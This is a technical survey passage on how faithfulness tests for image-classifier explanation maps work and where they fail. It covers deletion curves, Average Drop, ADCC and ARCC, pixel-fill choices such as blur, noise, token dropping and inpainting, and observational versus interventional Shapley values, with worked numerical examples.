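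Patch size also affects the test. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that changing pixels independently, even slightly, can greatly change a classifier's score. Larger patches reduce this problem but make the ranking less precise. If an explanation gives a cat's whiskers a score of 1, and they fill a tenth of a patch that otherwise scores 0, the patch averages 0.1 and ranks below a patch of fur that scores 0.2 throughout.

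The number of patches removed per step also determines which parts of the curve the tester sees. Removing two patches at a time from the cat photograph raises map A's area from 0.30 to 0.35 and leaves map B's at 0.50. The tester also can't tell whether the face or the body came first. Smaller steps take more computing time, though. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs of the classifier for one map.

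The choice of better map can also depend on when the tester stops removing pixels. Suppose one map's curve runs 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and another's runs 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. A tester who stops after one patch would prefer the first map, because its curve has dropped to 0.3. Over the whole curve, the second map does better, with an area of 0.30 against 0.35. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), testers typically remove every pixel, but some studies stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent. Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7 per cent because they didn't care how a map ordered the irrelevant regions. That's sensible if the evidence is compact, but it could miss a second, redundant piece of evidence that the map ranks too low.

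Finally, the tester can divide each curve by its starting score so that every image counts equally, but this can change which method ranks higher. Suppose one method has deletion areas of 0.30 and 0.16 on two photographs, and another has 0.40 and 0.08. The averages are 0.23 and 0.24, so the first method is slightly better. If the photographs start at 0.9 and 0.2, dividing by those scores gives averages of 0.57 and 0.42, and the second method is clearly better. AOPC subtracts the starting score instead, which cannot change the ranking because all the methods start from the same scores.

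*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests how much such choices matter by ranking eight explanation methods using six networks, four image datasets and both removal orders. The rankings often changed with the network, dataset and order, but were much more stable across versions of one network saved at different points in its training. So a claim that one method beats another may hold for only one network and one dataset.

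### Why different classifiers need separate comparisons

A deletion area depends on the classifier as well as the map. Petsiuk and colleagues found lower, and therefore better, deletion areas on VGG16 than on ResNet50 for all four methods they compared. They wrote that their results were better for ResNet50, which seemed natural because it is the more accurate network, but this was true of insertion (where RISE scored 0.727 on ResNet50 and 0.666 on VGG16), not deletion. A network whose score collapses whenever part of the image is missing will tend to have small areas under both curves, so it will look good on deletion and bad on insertion whatever the map.

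In *Look at the Variance!*, the insertion area for a random pixel order ranged from 0.115 to 0.233 across four networks. Gradient times input, an old explanation method, scored 0.194 on a network where the random order scored 0.233, and 0.219 on one where the random order scored 0.166. Its two scores were similar, even though it was worse than random on the first network and better than random on the second.

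The number of classes can also affect the deletion area. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports a deletion area for LIME of 0.388 on handwritten digits and 0.051 on ImageNet. An undecided classifier gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1 but each of a thousand ImageNet classes only 0.001, so the curve has a lower floor on ImageNet. The smaller area therefore probably doesn't mean that LIME is several times more faithful on photographs.

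Samek and colleagues found that AOPC rose with accuracy as a network trained on CIFAR-10, and suggested that map quality could help assess a network without labelled images. The maps may well have improved, but AOPC is a difference between scores, so it could also rise because the network became more confident, even if the ranking of the regions stayed the same.

A fair comparison uses the same classifier and images for every method and includes the result for a random order. Subtracting the random result helps but doesn't make scores fully comparable across image collections. Samek and colleagues found a smaller gap between random and informed orders on cluttered scenes, probably because such scenes contain evidence almost everywhere.

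### Comparing scores with their effects

The tests so far ignore the size of the scores. Sensitivity-n, the correlation test introduced earlier, takes it into account. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write this correlation as

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\right)$$

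where $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $S$ is a random set of $n$ features, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without them. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is stricter. It treats the map as a prediction of how far the output will move and measures the squared error:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - \left[f(x) - f(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

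$I$ is a random change to the image, and $\phi^{\top} I$ is the change in output that the map predicts. Lower is better.

A third measure, the SaCo coefficient, compares groups of pixels in pairs. The tester sorts the pixels into equal groups by score and removes each group separately from the full image. For every pair of groups, the gap between their average scores counts as positive if removing the higher-scored group had the greater effect, and as negative otherwise. If $w_{ij}$ is this signed gap, the coefficient is

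$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} |w_{ij}|}$$

which ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a map gives three patches scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing each one alone lowers the output by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. With sets of one patch, the correlation is 0.80. If each patch is either on or off, and the test switches off one at a time, infidelity is 0.02. For SaCo, the gaps between pairs of scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the last has the wrong sign, so $F$ is 0.6. Doubling every score in the map leaves the correlation and SaCo unchanged but raises infidelity to about 0.25. Infidelity therefore suits only maps whose scores are meant as amounts of output, since a method that produces relative scores could fail because of its units.

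Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, used SaCo on a network that estimates a person's pulse from a video of their face. They prefer it to a deletion curve because each step of the curve builds on all the earlier removals, which mixes the effects of different groups. SaCo is therefore better for measuring one group at a time, but it misses redundant evidence, such as a cat's two eyes when they are in different groups. A deletion curve eventually removes both eyes and records the drop.

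Infidelity has the same weakness if the test changes one feature at a time. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20, where removing the features individually lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. A map with those scores has zero infidelity, but that result covers only the changes the tester chose to make. Removing the map's two highest-scored features together lowers the output by only 14, while removing its two lowest-scored features together lowers it by 19.

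### Average Drop and the almost constant map

Average Drop takes a different approach. The tester rescales the map $M$ to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, so that high-scored areas stay bright and low-scored areas go dark. The drop for one image is

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; f(x) - f(x \odot M)\right)}{f(x)}$$

and the final result is the average over many images. Lower is better. A companion measure, Average Increase, is the percentage of images whose score goes up after masking.

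Average Drop is flawed because a map of ones leaves the image unchanged and so gets a perfect score of zero. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with Fake-CAM, a map that gives all pixels but one the same weight. On four networks, its Average Drop was between 0.15 and 0.38 per cent, which is almost perfect. Its Average Increase was 44 to 48 per cent, because changing one pixel raises the class score about as often as it lowers it. Uninformative maps like this are less likely to score well on deletion and insertion. On one of the networks, Fake-CAM's deletion area was 0.33 and its insertion area was 0.36, as similar as one would expect from a ranking with almost no information.

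Using the inverted map doesn't solve the problem. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) includes a measure called Average Drop in Deletion, which keeps only what the map marks as unimportant and treats a larger drop as better. For Fake-CAM, that leaves one pixel on a black image, so the drop should be nearly total and Fake-CAM should again score best.

Average Gain is more useful than Average Increase because it measures how much the masked image raises the class score, not just how often. Fake-CAM barely changes the image, so its gains are tiny. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prefer Average Gain for this reason in *SL-CBM*, where they compare classifiers that identify human-named concepts, such as "horn", before choosing a class. An older classifier, PCBM with a ResNet50 network, had an Average Drop of only 0.63 per cent, against 3.68 per cent for their own SL-CBM. But PCBM's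 Average Increase was 46 per cent and its Average Gain was only 0.65 per cent, against a gain of 13.6 per cent for SL-CBM. PCBM's results are close to those of a map that does nothing. The masks may have left its images almost intact, or its scores may change little when images are dimmed.

Average Gain is also biased. It is high when the map hides something that was lowering the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is already certain, or if it uses the whole image, even a perfectly faithful map can't raise the score much.

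Poppi and colleagues instead combined Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map, so it penalizes maps that highlight everything. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map made from the masked image. Their composite score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}\right)^{-1}$$

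A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its parts is. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is practically zero. Researchers still use the score. *JAFAR* (2025), for example, reports it with Average Drop and Average Gain for Grad-CAM maps of a vision transformer.

In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues showed that a map can score well on ADCC without depending on the image. Their HalfCAM gives every pixel 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying an image by this map halves its brightness, which often has little effect on a network's class score. Complexity is only 0.5, and coherency is perfect because HalfCAM produces the same map for any image. If the dimming lowered the class score by 10 per cent, ADCC would be 0.73. In their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable with those of real explanation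 methods.

Their proposed composite, ARCC, replaces the Average Drop term with ROAD, a removal test that fills in missing pixels from their surroundings. The version they use removes 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the pixels and averages the gap between the scores from removing the least relevant pixels first and the most relevant first. HalfCAM barely ranks the pixels, so the gap is small. If the gap were 0.02, HalfCAM's ARCC would be only 0.06.

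ARCC also responds to the size of the scores. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of one map to the power of one eighth, which brightens the faint areas without changing the ranking. ROAD stayed at 0.71, but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. Whether it should have fallen depends on how much of the image the classifier uses, but Complexity is computed without the classifier, so it penalizes a broad map even when the classifier uses most of the image.

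On a test set where the only useful evidence was small planted shapes, ARCC agreed best with the known answer and Average Drop agreed worst. A measure that favours compact maps probably has an advantage when the evidence is small. On a second set, of artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC did about as well as ROAD alone, and Average Drop again came last.

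## Blanking, blurring, noise and dropped tokens

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) uses a photograph that a ResNet-50 labels "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.391, while greying out parts of the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. The background may carry some evidence, but the larger drop probably occurred because a freight car among grey shapes is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The results are therefore weak evidence that the background matters more than the car.

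A blanked pixel still has a colour, and black can count as evidence for a dark object. A blanked patch also has edges, and the filters of a convolutional network respond to them as they would to the edges of a real object. Training images rarely contain blanked patches, so training does little to make the classifier's output sensible on images that do. This difference between the edited images and the training images is called distribution shift. Because of it, the score can fall because evidence was removed or because the image looks unusual, and a deletion curve shows only the combined effect.

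### Holes that look like a crossword

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs. A ResNet-50 that had correctly classified a flatworm changed its prediction to "crossword puzzle" when random patches were black, and to "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" when patches were removed in two other orders. Across many ImageNet photographs, blacking out a random half of the patches concentrated the network's predictions in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With only a quarter of the image black, most of its changed predictions had little to do with the original class. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, meaning that the classifier responds to the pattern of holes instead of the remaining picture.

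The network also changed its answers quickly when the least important patches were blacked out first. That alone would be weak evidence that the black patches themselves caused the changes, because the explanation map used to rank the patches could be wrong. The change from "flatworm" to "crossword" is stronger evidence, because a grid of black squares looks like a crossword and a flatworm with parts missing does not.

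Missingness bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues compared four maps on ResNet-50: LIME maps from the network itself, from an identical network trained from a different random start, and from a vision transformer, plus a map of random scores. Removing the highest-scored patches changed the network's answers at about the same rate for all four. A random order can even look better than a real map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that randomly placed holes add patterns that confuse the classifier more than orderly removal does.

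### Constant colours and noise

Black is a popular fill, partly because its pixel values are zero, which seems neutral. But many programs shift and rescale the colours before an image enters the network, so zero then represents the average colour of the training set. Setting pixels to zero after this step produces a grey patch, not a black one. Two papers that both report setting pixels to zero may therefore use different fills.

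Filling a patch with any constant colour removes its texture but doesn't change pixels that already have that colour, so a black fill can't remove a black cat's fur. If the fur is the main evidence for "cat", a map that ranks it first could get a poor deletion score with a black fill and a good one with white. The dataset mean is closer to most pixels than black or white, so it usually leaves softer edges, but the patches are still flat and have visible outlines. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with the dataset mean, one random colour per image, and a random colour for every pixel, and the results closely matched those for black.

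Another option is to fill each superpixel with its own average colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring superpixels and found that this method hid less from the classifier than using one colour for all of them. It hid even less as the number of superpixels grew, because small superpixels are already nearly uniform and their average colours form a mosaic of the original picture.

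Noise replaces removed pixels with random values, so it covers dark and bright areas equally well. It also adds a fine, high-contrast texture that photographs rarely contain, and the score can change from one random draw to the next.

Agarwal and Nguyen compared several fills by covering the whole bird in 1,000 photographs and checking whether Inception-v3, another convolutional network, still gave the right class. It was right for 92.3 per cent of the original photographs, 26.4 per cent with the bird blurred, 13.3 per cent with the bird grey and 4.4 per cent with noise. They took low accuracy as a sign of effective removal, but noise could also lower accuracy by disrupting the classifier. The higher accuracy with blur is easier to interpret, because something in the image must still help identify the class, whether the blurred bird, its outline or the surroundings.

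### What blur keeps

Blur replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell curve, and the tester chooses its width, $\sigma$. The colours come from the scene and the patch has no hard border, so the result looks more like an out-of-focus photograph than a damaged one. Jain and colleagues found that ResNets showed less missingness bias with blur than with constant colours, although some remained.

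The drawback is that blur only removes detail. If light and dark stripes repeat every $\lambda$ pixels, blurring multiplies their contrast by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

A blur with $\sigma = 10$ removes stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, but stripes that repeat every 50 pixels keep 45 per cent of their contrast, and those that repeat every 100 pixels keep 82 per cent. In an image 224 pixels wide, it would remove a cat's whiskers but leave its colour and rough shape. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs at this setting, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, far above the 0.001 of a random guess. Many deletion curves therefore can't fall very far with this fill, however good the map is.

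Blur also barely changes areas that are already smooth, such as a clear sky. If a classifier uses blue sky as evidence for "airliner", a faithful map will mark the sky, but blurring the sky will hardly lower the score.

The experimenter has to choose how strong the blur is. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, describe a trade-off in which a slight blur adds almost no artifacts but removes almost no information, while a very strong one turns the image into a nearly constant colour. They required ResNet-50's accuracy to drop to zero on fully blurred images, and chose $\sigma = 14$.

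Even $\sigma$ doesn't fully describe the fill. Jain and colleagues used $\sigma = 10$ but cut the bell curve off 10 pixels from its centre, which reduced its effective width to between 5 and 6 pixels. When they blurred entire images, they could still roughly make out what the images showed.

### The blurred-image test of XRAI

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced an explanation method, also called XRAI, that uses Integrated Gradients to score whole regions of an image. It also introduced a blur-based test that resembles insertion. The test starts with a fully blurred image and gradually sharpens the areas that a map scores highest.

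Instead of counting restored pixels, Kapishnikov and colleagues plot the score against the amount of information in the image, which they estimate from the size of the compressed file:

$$\text{information level} = \frac{\text{compressed size of the partly sharpened image}}{\text{compressed size of the original}}$$

Blurred areas compress better than detailed ones. The vertical axis shows either the classifier's accuracy over many images at each information level or the class probability as a share of its original value. A larger area under the curve is better.

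Information is measured because some pixels are more informative than others. A few pixels along a cat's outline can identify the animal, while the same number from the middle of its fur may not. But compressed size also depends on the shape of the map. A scattered map creates many small boundaries between sharp and blurred pixels, which take up space in the file, so it can reach a higher information level than a compact map that restores the same evidence. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that counting pixels is unfair to connected regions, partly because people find cluttered images harder to understand. That reason concerns a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, and it favours XRAI, which produces connected regions.

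On ResNet-50, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.728 for XRAI and 0.727 for Grad-CAM. On the probability curve, Grad-CAM scored higher, 0.760 to 0.749, so the paper's claim that XRAI outperforms all the other methods is too strong. An edge detector scored 0.552 on accuracy, above the plain gradient at 0.532 and Integrated Gradients with a black reference at 0.527. Random scores reached 0.473. The gradient methods may be that poor, but blur removes edges more thoroughly than anything else, so a test that starts from a blurred image may give a high score to any map that restores them.

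### Separating lost evidence from artifacts

Brocki and Chung tried to measure how much of a drop in accuracy comes from artifacts. They call the area above the accuracy curve $F$ when the most relevant pixels go first and $U$ when the least relevant go first. Each area has one part due to lost information and one due to artifacts:

$$F = F_I + F_A, \qquad U = U_I + U_A$$

Only the totals $F$ and $U$ are measurable. The artifacts in the least-relevant-first test can't exceed its whole drop, so $U_A$ is at most $U$. But artifacts might be stronger in the other order, for example because the highest-scored pixels form different shapes. To estimate this difference, Brocki and Chung took masks made for other images, shifted them by 10 to 100 pixels and repeated both tests. A misplaced mask has no connection with the evidence in the image, so both orders should lose the same amount of information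 on average. Any difference between the new areas, $F^s$ and $U^s$, should then come from artifacts, which gives

$$F_A \le U + F^s - U^s$$

Brocki and Chung applied this to the first 20 per cent of pixels, using blur and ResNet-50. The area was 0.060 for SmoothGrad, 0.057 for its squared version, 0.048 for Integrated Gradients, 0.038 for the plain gradient and 0.021 for random scores. Artifacts could explain at most 0.002 of the area for SmoothGrad, and the bounds for all four real methods were between 0.002 and 0.004, too small to change the ranking.

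This is reassuring for blur, but the calculation assumes that the effects of lost evidence and artifacts add together. An artifact that has no effect on an otherwise intact image could change the classifier's answer once the best evidence is gone. Misplaced masks seldom remove the best evidence, so tests that use them could miss this, and the true effect of artifacts could be larger than the bound.

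*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) instead gives an edited image less weight the less it resembles the training data.

### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the tester has to replace the removed pixels with something. A vision transformer processes a set of tokens and can run on fewer of them. Jain and colleagues turn all the patches into tokens, attach their positions, and then delete the tokens of the removed patches. If half of 196 patches are removed, the network runs on the other 98 and the class token.

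Attention masking achieves the same thing by keeping the other tokens from drawing on the removed ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the raw score that determines how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, the attention weight becomes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k m_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $m_j$ is 0 for a removed patch and 1 for any other token. If a token draws on three patches with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The edit adds no colour and no edges.

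With dropped tokens, a small vision transformer either still recognised the flatworm or answered "sea slug", a reasonable mistake. The comparison of LIME maps also worked much better. Dropping tokens according to the transformer's own map changed the most answers, followed by using the map of an identical network trained from different starting weights. Using the ResNet's map or random scores changed few answers.

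Part of the reduction in bias comes from the transformer architecture rather than from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the same transformer, it showed much less bias than the ResNet, although more than with dropped tokens.

A transformer trained on complete images has never processed an image with half its tokens missing, so some distribution shift remains. This seems to matter little, because a transformer trained with half the patches missing behaved much like the original. The practical limits are more serious. Dropping tokens doesn't work for convolutional networks, and it removes a whole patch even when the region being removed only touches the patch's corner. The positions of the missing tokens also still reveal the shape of the removed region.

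### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid holes altogether. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255. They change every value by one step, up or down, in whichever direction makes the classifier worse:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

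$L$ is the loss, which rises as the probability of the class falls. People can't see the change, but it usually lowers the probability considerably. The test then follows the map's order to undo the change and tracks the probability as it recovers. A large area under the curve is good.

Nieradzik and colleagues compared 14 explanation methods and two controls, random scores and an edge detector, on 15 combinations of network and image collection. A good test should rank the controls at the bottom, and the new test ranked them last and second to last in all 15 cases. Deletion with a black fill ranked random scores last in only two cases and gave them an average area of 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310 (lower is better). Insertion into a blurred image ranked random scores last in 12 cases.

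The new curves were also smoother, with 97 per cent of steps going up, compared with about 67 per cent for insertion into a black image. Nieradzik and colleagues treat downward steps as a symptom of distribution shift, because revealing more of an image shouldn't destroy information. But a step can also go down without any artifact. For example, uncovering a cat can lower the probability of "boxer".

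A bigger problem is that the test favours gradients. For such small changes, the loss rises by approximately

$$\sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{255}\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

so undoing the change at one pixel recovers an amount proportional to the size of its gradient. The best order is therefore close to a ranking of the pixels by gradient size. SmoothGrad came first on average, at 0.562, and the plain gradient second, at 0.544, as one would expect from the formula. Like the gradient, the test can miss evidence when the output no longer responds to small changes. It also leaves the whole object visible, so it measures sensitivity and not what happens when evidence disappears. Nor does a tiny change guarantee a familiar image, since the test picks the change precisely because it misleads the network.

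### How the fill changes the ranking

The choice of fill can also change which explanation method ranks highest. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran 40 versions of a removal test on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fills, four patch sizes and two networks. These versions produced 17 different rankings of the same methods when the most relevant patches were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders was about zero when the fill was constant and about 0.6 when the fill was computed from neighbouring pixels.

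A researcher who wants a particular method to win can therefore look for a version of the test in which it wins. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes to an evaluation's settings can greatly alter the outcome, and proposes ranking the methods by their results across many settings.

Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the area under the deletion curve for a random order. When this area is large, the classifier is still using the evidence that remains, so they take it as a sign of a reliable fill. The area also depends on the classifier. One of their two ResNet-50s, trained on heavily altered images, stayed confident even when the dataset mean covered much of a photograph, while the other, with simpler training, did not. Patches from other training photographs looked natural but made a poor fill because they contradicted the rest of the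 image. Patches painted in by a generative model gave the largest areas, similar to those for dropped tokens in a vision transformer.

However, a large random area isn't enough to show that a fill is good, because a very weak blur would produce one by removing almost nothing.

The random area also limits how far a real map can pull ahead. If it is $R$, no map can beat it by more than $R$ when the most relevant patches go first, because an area can't be negative. When the least relevant go first, the largest possible lead is $1 - R$. Across the 40 versions, the differences between methods grew with $R$ in the most-relevant-first test (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank in the least-relevant-first test (−0.92). Subtracting one area from the other cancels $R$:

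$$(A_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - R) + (R - A_{\mathrm{MoRF}}) = A_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - A_{\mathrm{MoRF}}$$

This gap, which Su and Luo also used, reduced the number of different rankings to seven.

### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues (September 2026) also compared fills. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier applies a vision transformer to each slice of a scan and then combines the slices. They removed patches in steps of 5 per cent and tracked the classifier's confidence.

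They had rescaled the brightness values to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their "black" was −10 and their "white" was 10, both outside the range of the test scans. They also tried the darkest value in each scan, and attention masking. The deletion areas, where lower is better, included these:

| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
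| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM's lead over random | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

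With the black fill, Grad-CAM was 0.008 better than a random order, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, it was 0.176 better, and the intervals were far apart. Nearly all of the increase in this difference came from the random order, whose area rose from 0.355 to 0.512.

A likely explanation is that the black patches made the classifier's confidence drop sharply wherever they were placed. If the classifier gave the same output for every blackened scan, the average confidence over the three classes would be one third, because the three probabilities add up to 1. The areas for the black fill are all close to that value.

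But comparing black with attention masking overstates the benefit of masking. The black fill value, −10, is darker than anything in the scans, and switching to each scan's darkest value gave Grad-CAM a lead of 0.153. Most of the improvement may therefore come from using a less extreme fill rather than from removing the patches from the network's calculations.

Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking more reliable, partly because it separates the methods more. A higher random area leaves more room for a lead, which should account for some of the extra separation. It can't account for all of it, because Grad-CAM's lead was 2 per cent of the random area with black and 34 per cent with attention masking.

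Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places with every fill, and HiResCAM came last among the real methods. GMAR is a possible exception, because the paper gives two areas for it with attention masking, 0.412 and about 0.445, and the higher one would put it behind HiResCAM. These results give little support to the paper's claim that rankings depend strongly on the fill. They suggest that attention masking made much the same ranking easier to detect, which is an improvement over a test that barely separates any map from random scores.

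Still, a test can give maps very different scores for reasons unrelated to their faithfulness. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) found that tests using simple fills often failed to separate real maps from random ones, yet ranked SmoothGrad first on convolutional networks. They suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps score well because they cause more artifacts. In the MRI study, scattered removal could instead lower the score. Removing pixels in random order leaves pieces of every region visible for a long time, while following a real map may remove a whole region at once, so even an unfaithful map made of solid regions might beat the random order.

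Another patient's map would be a stricter control, because it has a realistic shape but is unrelated to the scan. The comparison by Jain and colleagues is stronger evidence for token removal, because it sensibly ranked the network's own map first and the twin network's second. The MRI study has no such comparison, so its wider separation shows that its test is more sensitive, but not necessarily more accurate.

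The fills compare as follows:

| Fill | What it leaves | What it adds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white | Areas that already have that colour | Hard edges and an extreme colour | The holes can determine the answer |
| Dataset mean | Areas close to the mean colour | Flat patches, usually with softer edges | Still causes missingness bias in ResNets |
| Each region's own mean | A mosaic of the picture | Little | Hides less as the regions get smaller |
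| Noise | Almost nothing inside the patch | A fine, unnatural texture | A low score is hard to interpret |
| Blur | Colour, coarse shape and smooth areas | An out-of-focus look | The tester has to choose its strength |
| Dropped tokens or attention masking | The positions of the missing patches | No new image content | Works only for transformers and whole patches |
| One-step adversarial changes | The whole visible image | A pattern that misleads the network | Favours gradient maps and removes no evidence |

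## Filling removed pixels by inpainting

An inpainting program fills a gap in a picture with content that suits the surroundings. If a tester removes a bird's head from a photograph, the program may paint a new head or some foliage. The result has no grey square and usually no visible border, so it should resemble the classifier's training images more closely than simpler fills do.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) express the aim as an average. They want the score the classifier would give if it had no information about the removed region $r$, so they average over everything that could plausibly be there:

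$$f(x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\left[f(x_{\setminus r}, \tilde{x}_r)\right]$$

Here $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the image, and $\tilde{x}_r$ is one possible content of the gap, drawn according to its probability given the rest. This average is a conditional expectation. A fixed fill instead gives $f(x_{\setminus r}, b_r)$, the score with the same content $b_r$, such as black, in the gap regardless of its surroundings.

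Suppose the bird's body fits three species with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and filling in each species' head gives class scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.61. If the original photograph scored 0.9, the head added 0.29 to the score expected from the rest of the picture.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a generative model has to estimate them. Most tests draw only one fill per gap, which in this example would give 0.9, 0.2 or 0.1, but never 0.61. The randomness partly averages out over a large collection of photographs, but the result for any one photograph is unreliable. For a score between 0 and 1, it can take 25 draws to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

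Using the average fill instead of the average score doesn't solve this, because the average fill may be one that never occurs. For example, if a patch is black in half of the plausible images and white in the other half, the average fill is grey. Chang and colleagues nevertheless found that the average prediction of one of their generative models worked better than random draws from it.

### Two patches that always agree

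Even a perfect inpainter has a drawback. Suppose an image has a left patch and a right patch, which are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The classifier outputs the value of the left patch and doesn't use the right one. In the image to be explained, both patches are 1.

With a zero fill, removing the left patch lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing the right patch changes nothing. A perfect inpainter restores either patch from the other, so removing one never changes the output. If both are missing, it fills both with 1 half the time and with 0 the other half, so the output averages 0.5.

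It helps to include a third fill, which copies each missing patch from a randomly chosen image without looking at the other patch:

| Quantity | Zero fill | Patch from a random image | Perfect inpainter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output without the left patch | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output without the right patch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output without both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, left patch | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
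| Shapley value, right patch | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The random copy also averages over possible contents but assigns all the credit to the left patch. The equal split therefore comes from using one patch to predict the other, not from the averaging.

This affects deletion curves too. With a zero fill, the deletion area is 0.25 for a map that ranks the left patch first and 0.75 for a map that ranks the right patch first. With the perfect inpainter, both areas are 0.875, so the test can't distinguish a map of the patch the classifier uses from a map of the patch it ignores.

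The zero fill is also a problem because it produces an image with a 0 on the left and a 1 on the right, which never occurs in the data. This classifier handles that image sensibly because it's so simple, but a neural network might not.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues discuss the same choice for Shapley values. They call the version that predicts missing features from known ones observational, and the version that breaks the link between them interventional. In a coalition $S$ of known features, the two values are

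$$v_{\mathrm{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\mathrm{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

where $do$ means setting the known features by force, so that they carry no information about the others. A perfect inpainter computes the observational value, and the random copy in the table is a simple case of the interventional one.

Critics of the observational version point out that it breaks the Dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that can never change the model's output. Others object that the interventional version runs the model on impossible inputs. Chen and colleagues think both versions are legitimate, and call the interventional one "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data".

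They illustrate the difference with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no credit. Observational values gave it some, and gave the other features less, because it is correlated with them. Observational values can therefore help show whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature, such as sex, that its developers left out. But they would mislead someone who wanted to know which inputs the model uses.

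*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which predicts missing features only from their causes. When two features are correlated because of a common cause, this gives the same result as ignoring the correlation. That is probably the usual case in photographs, where neighbouring patches agree because they show the same object, not because one causes the other. The causal version would then give the right patch in the example no credit.

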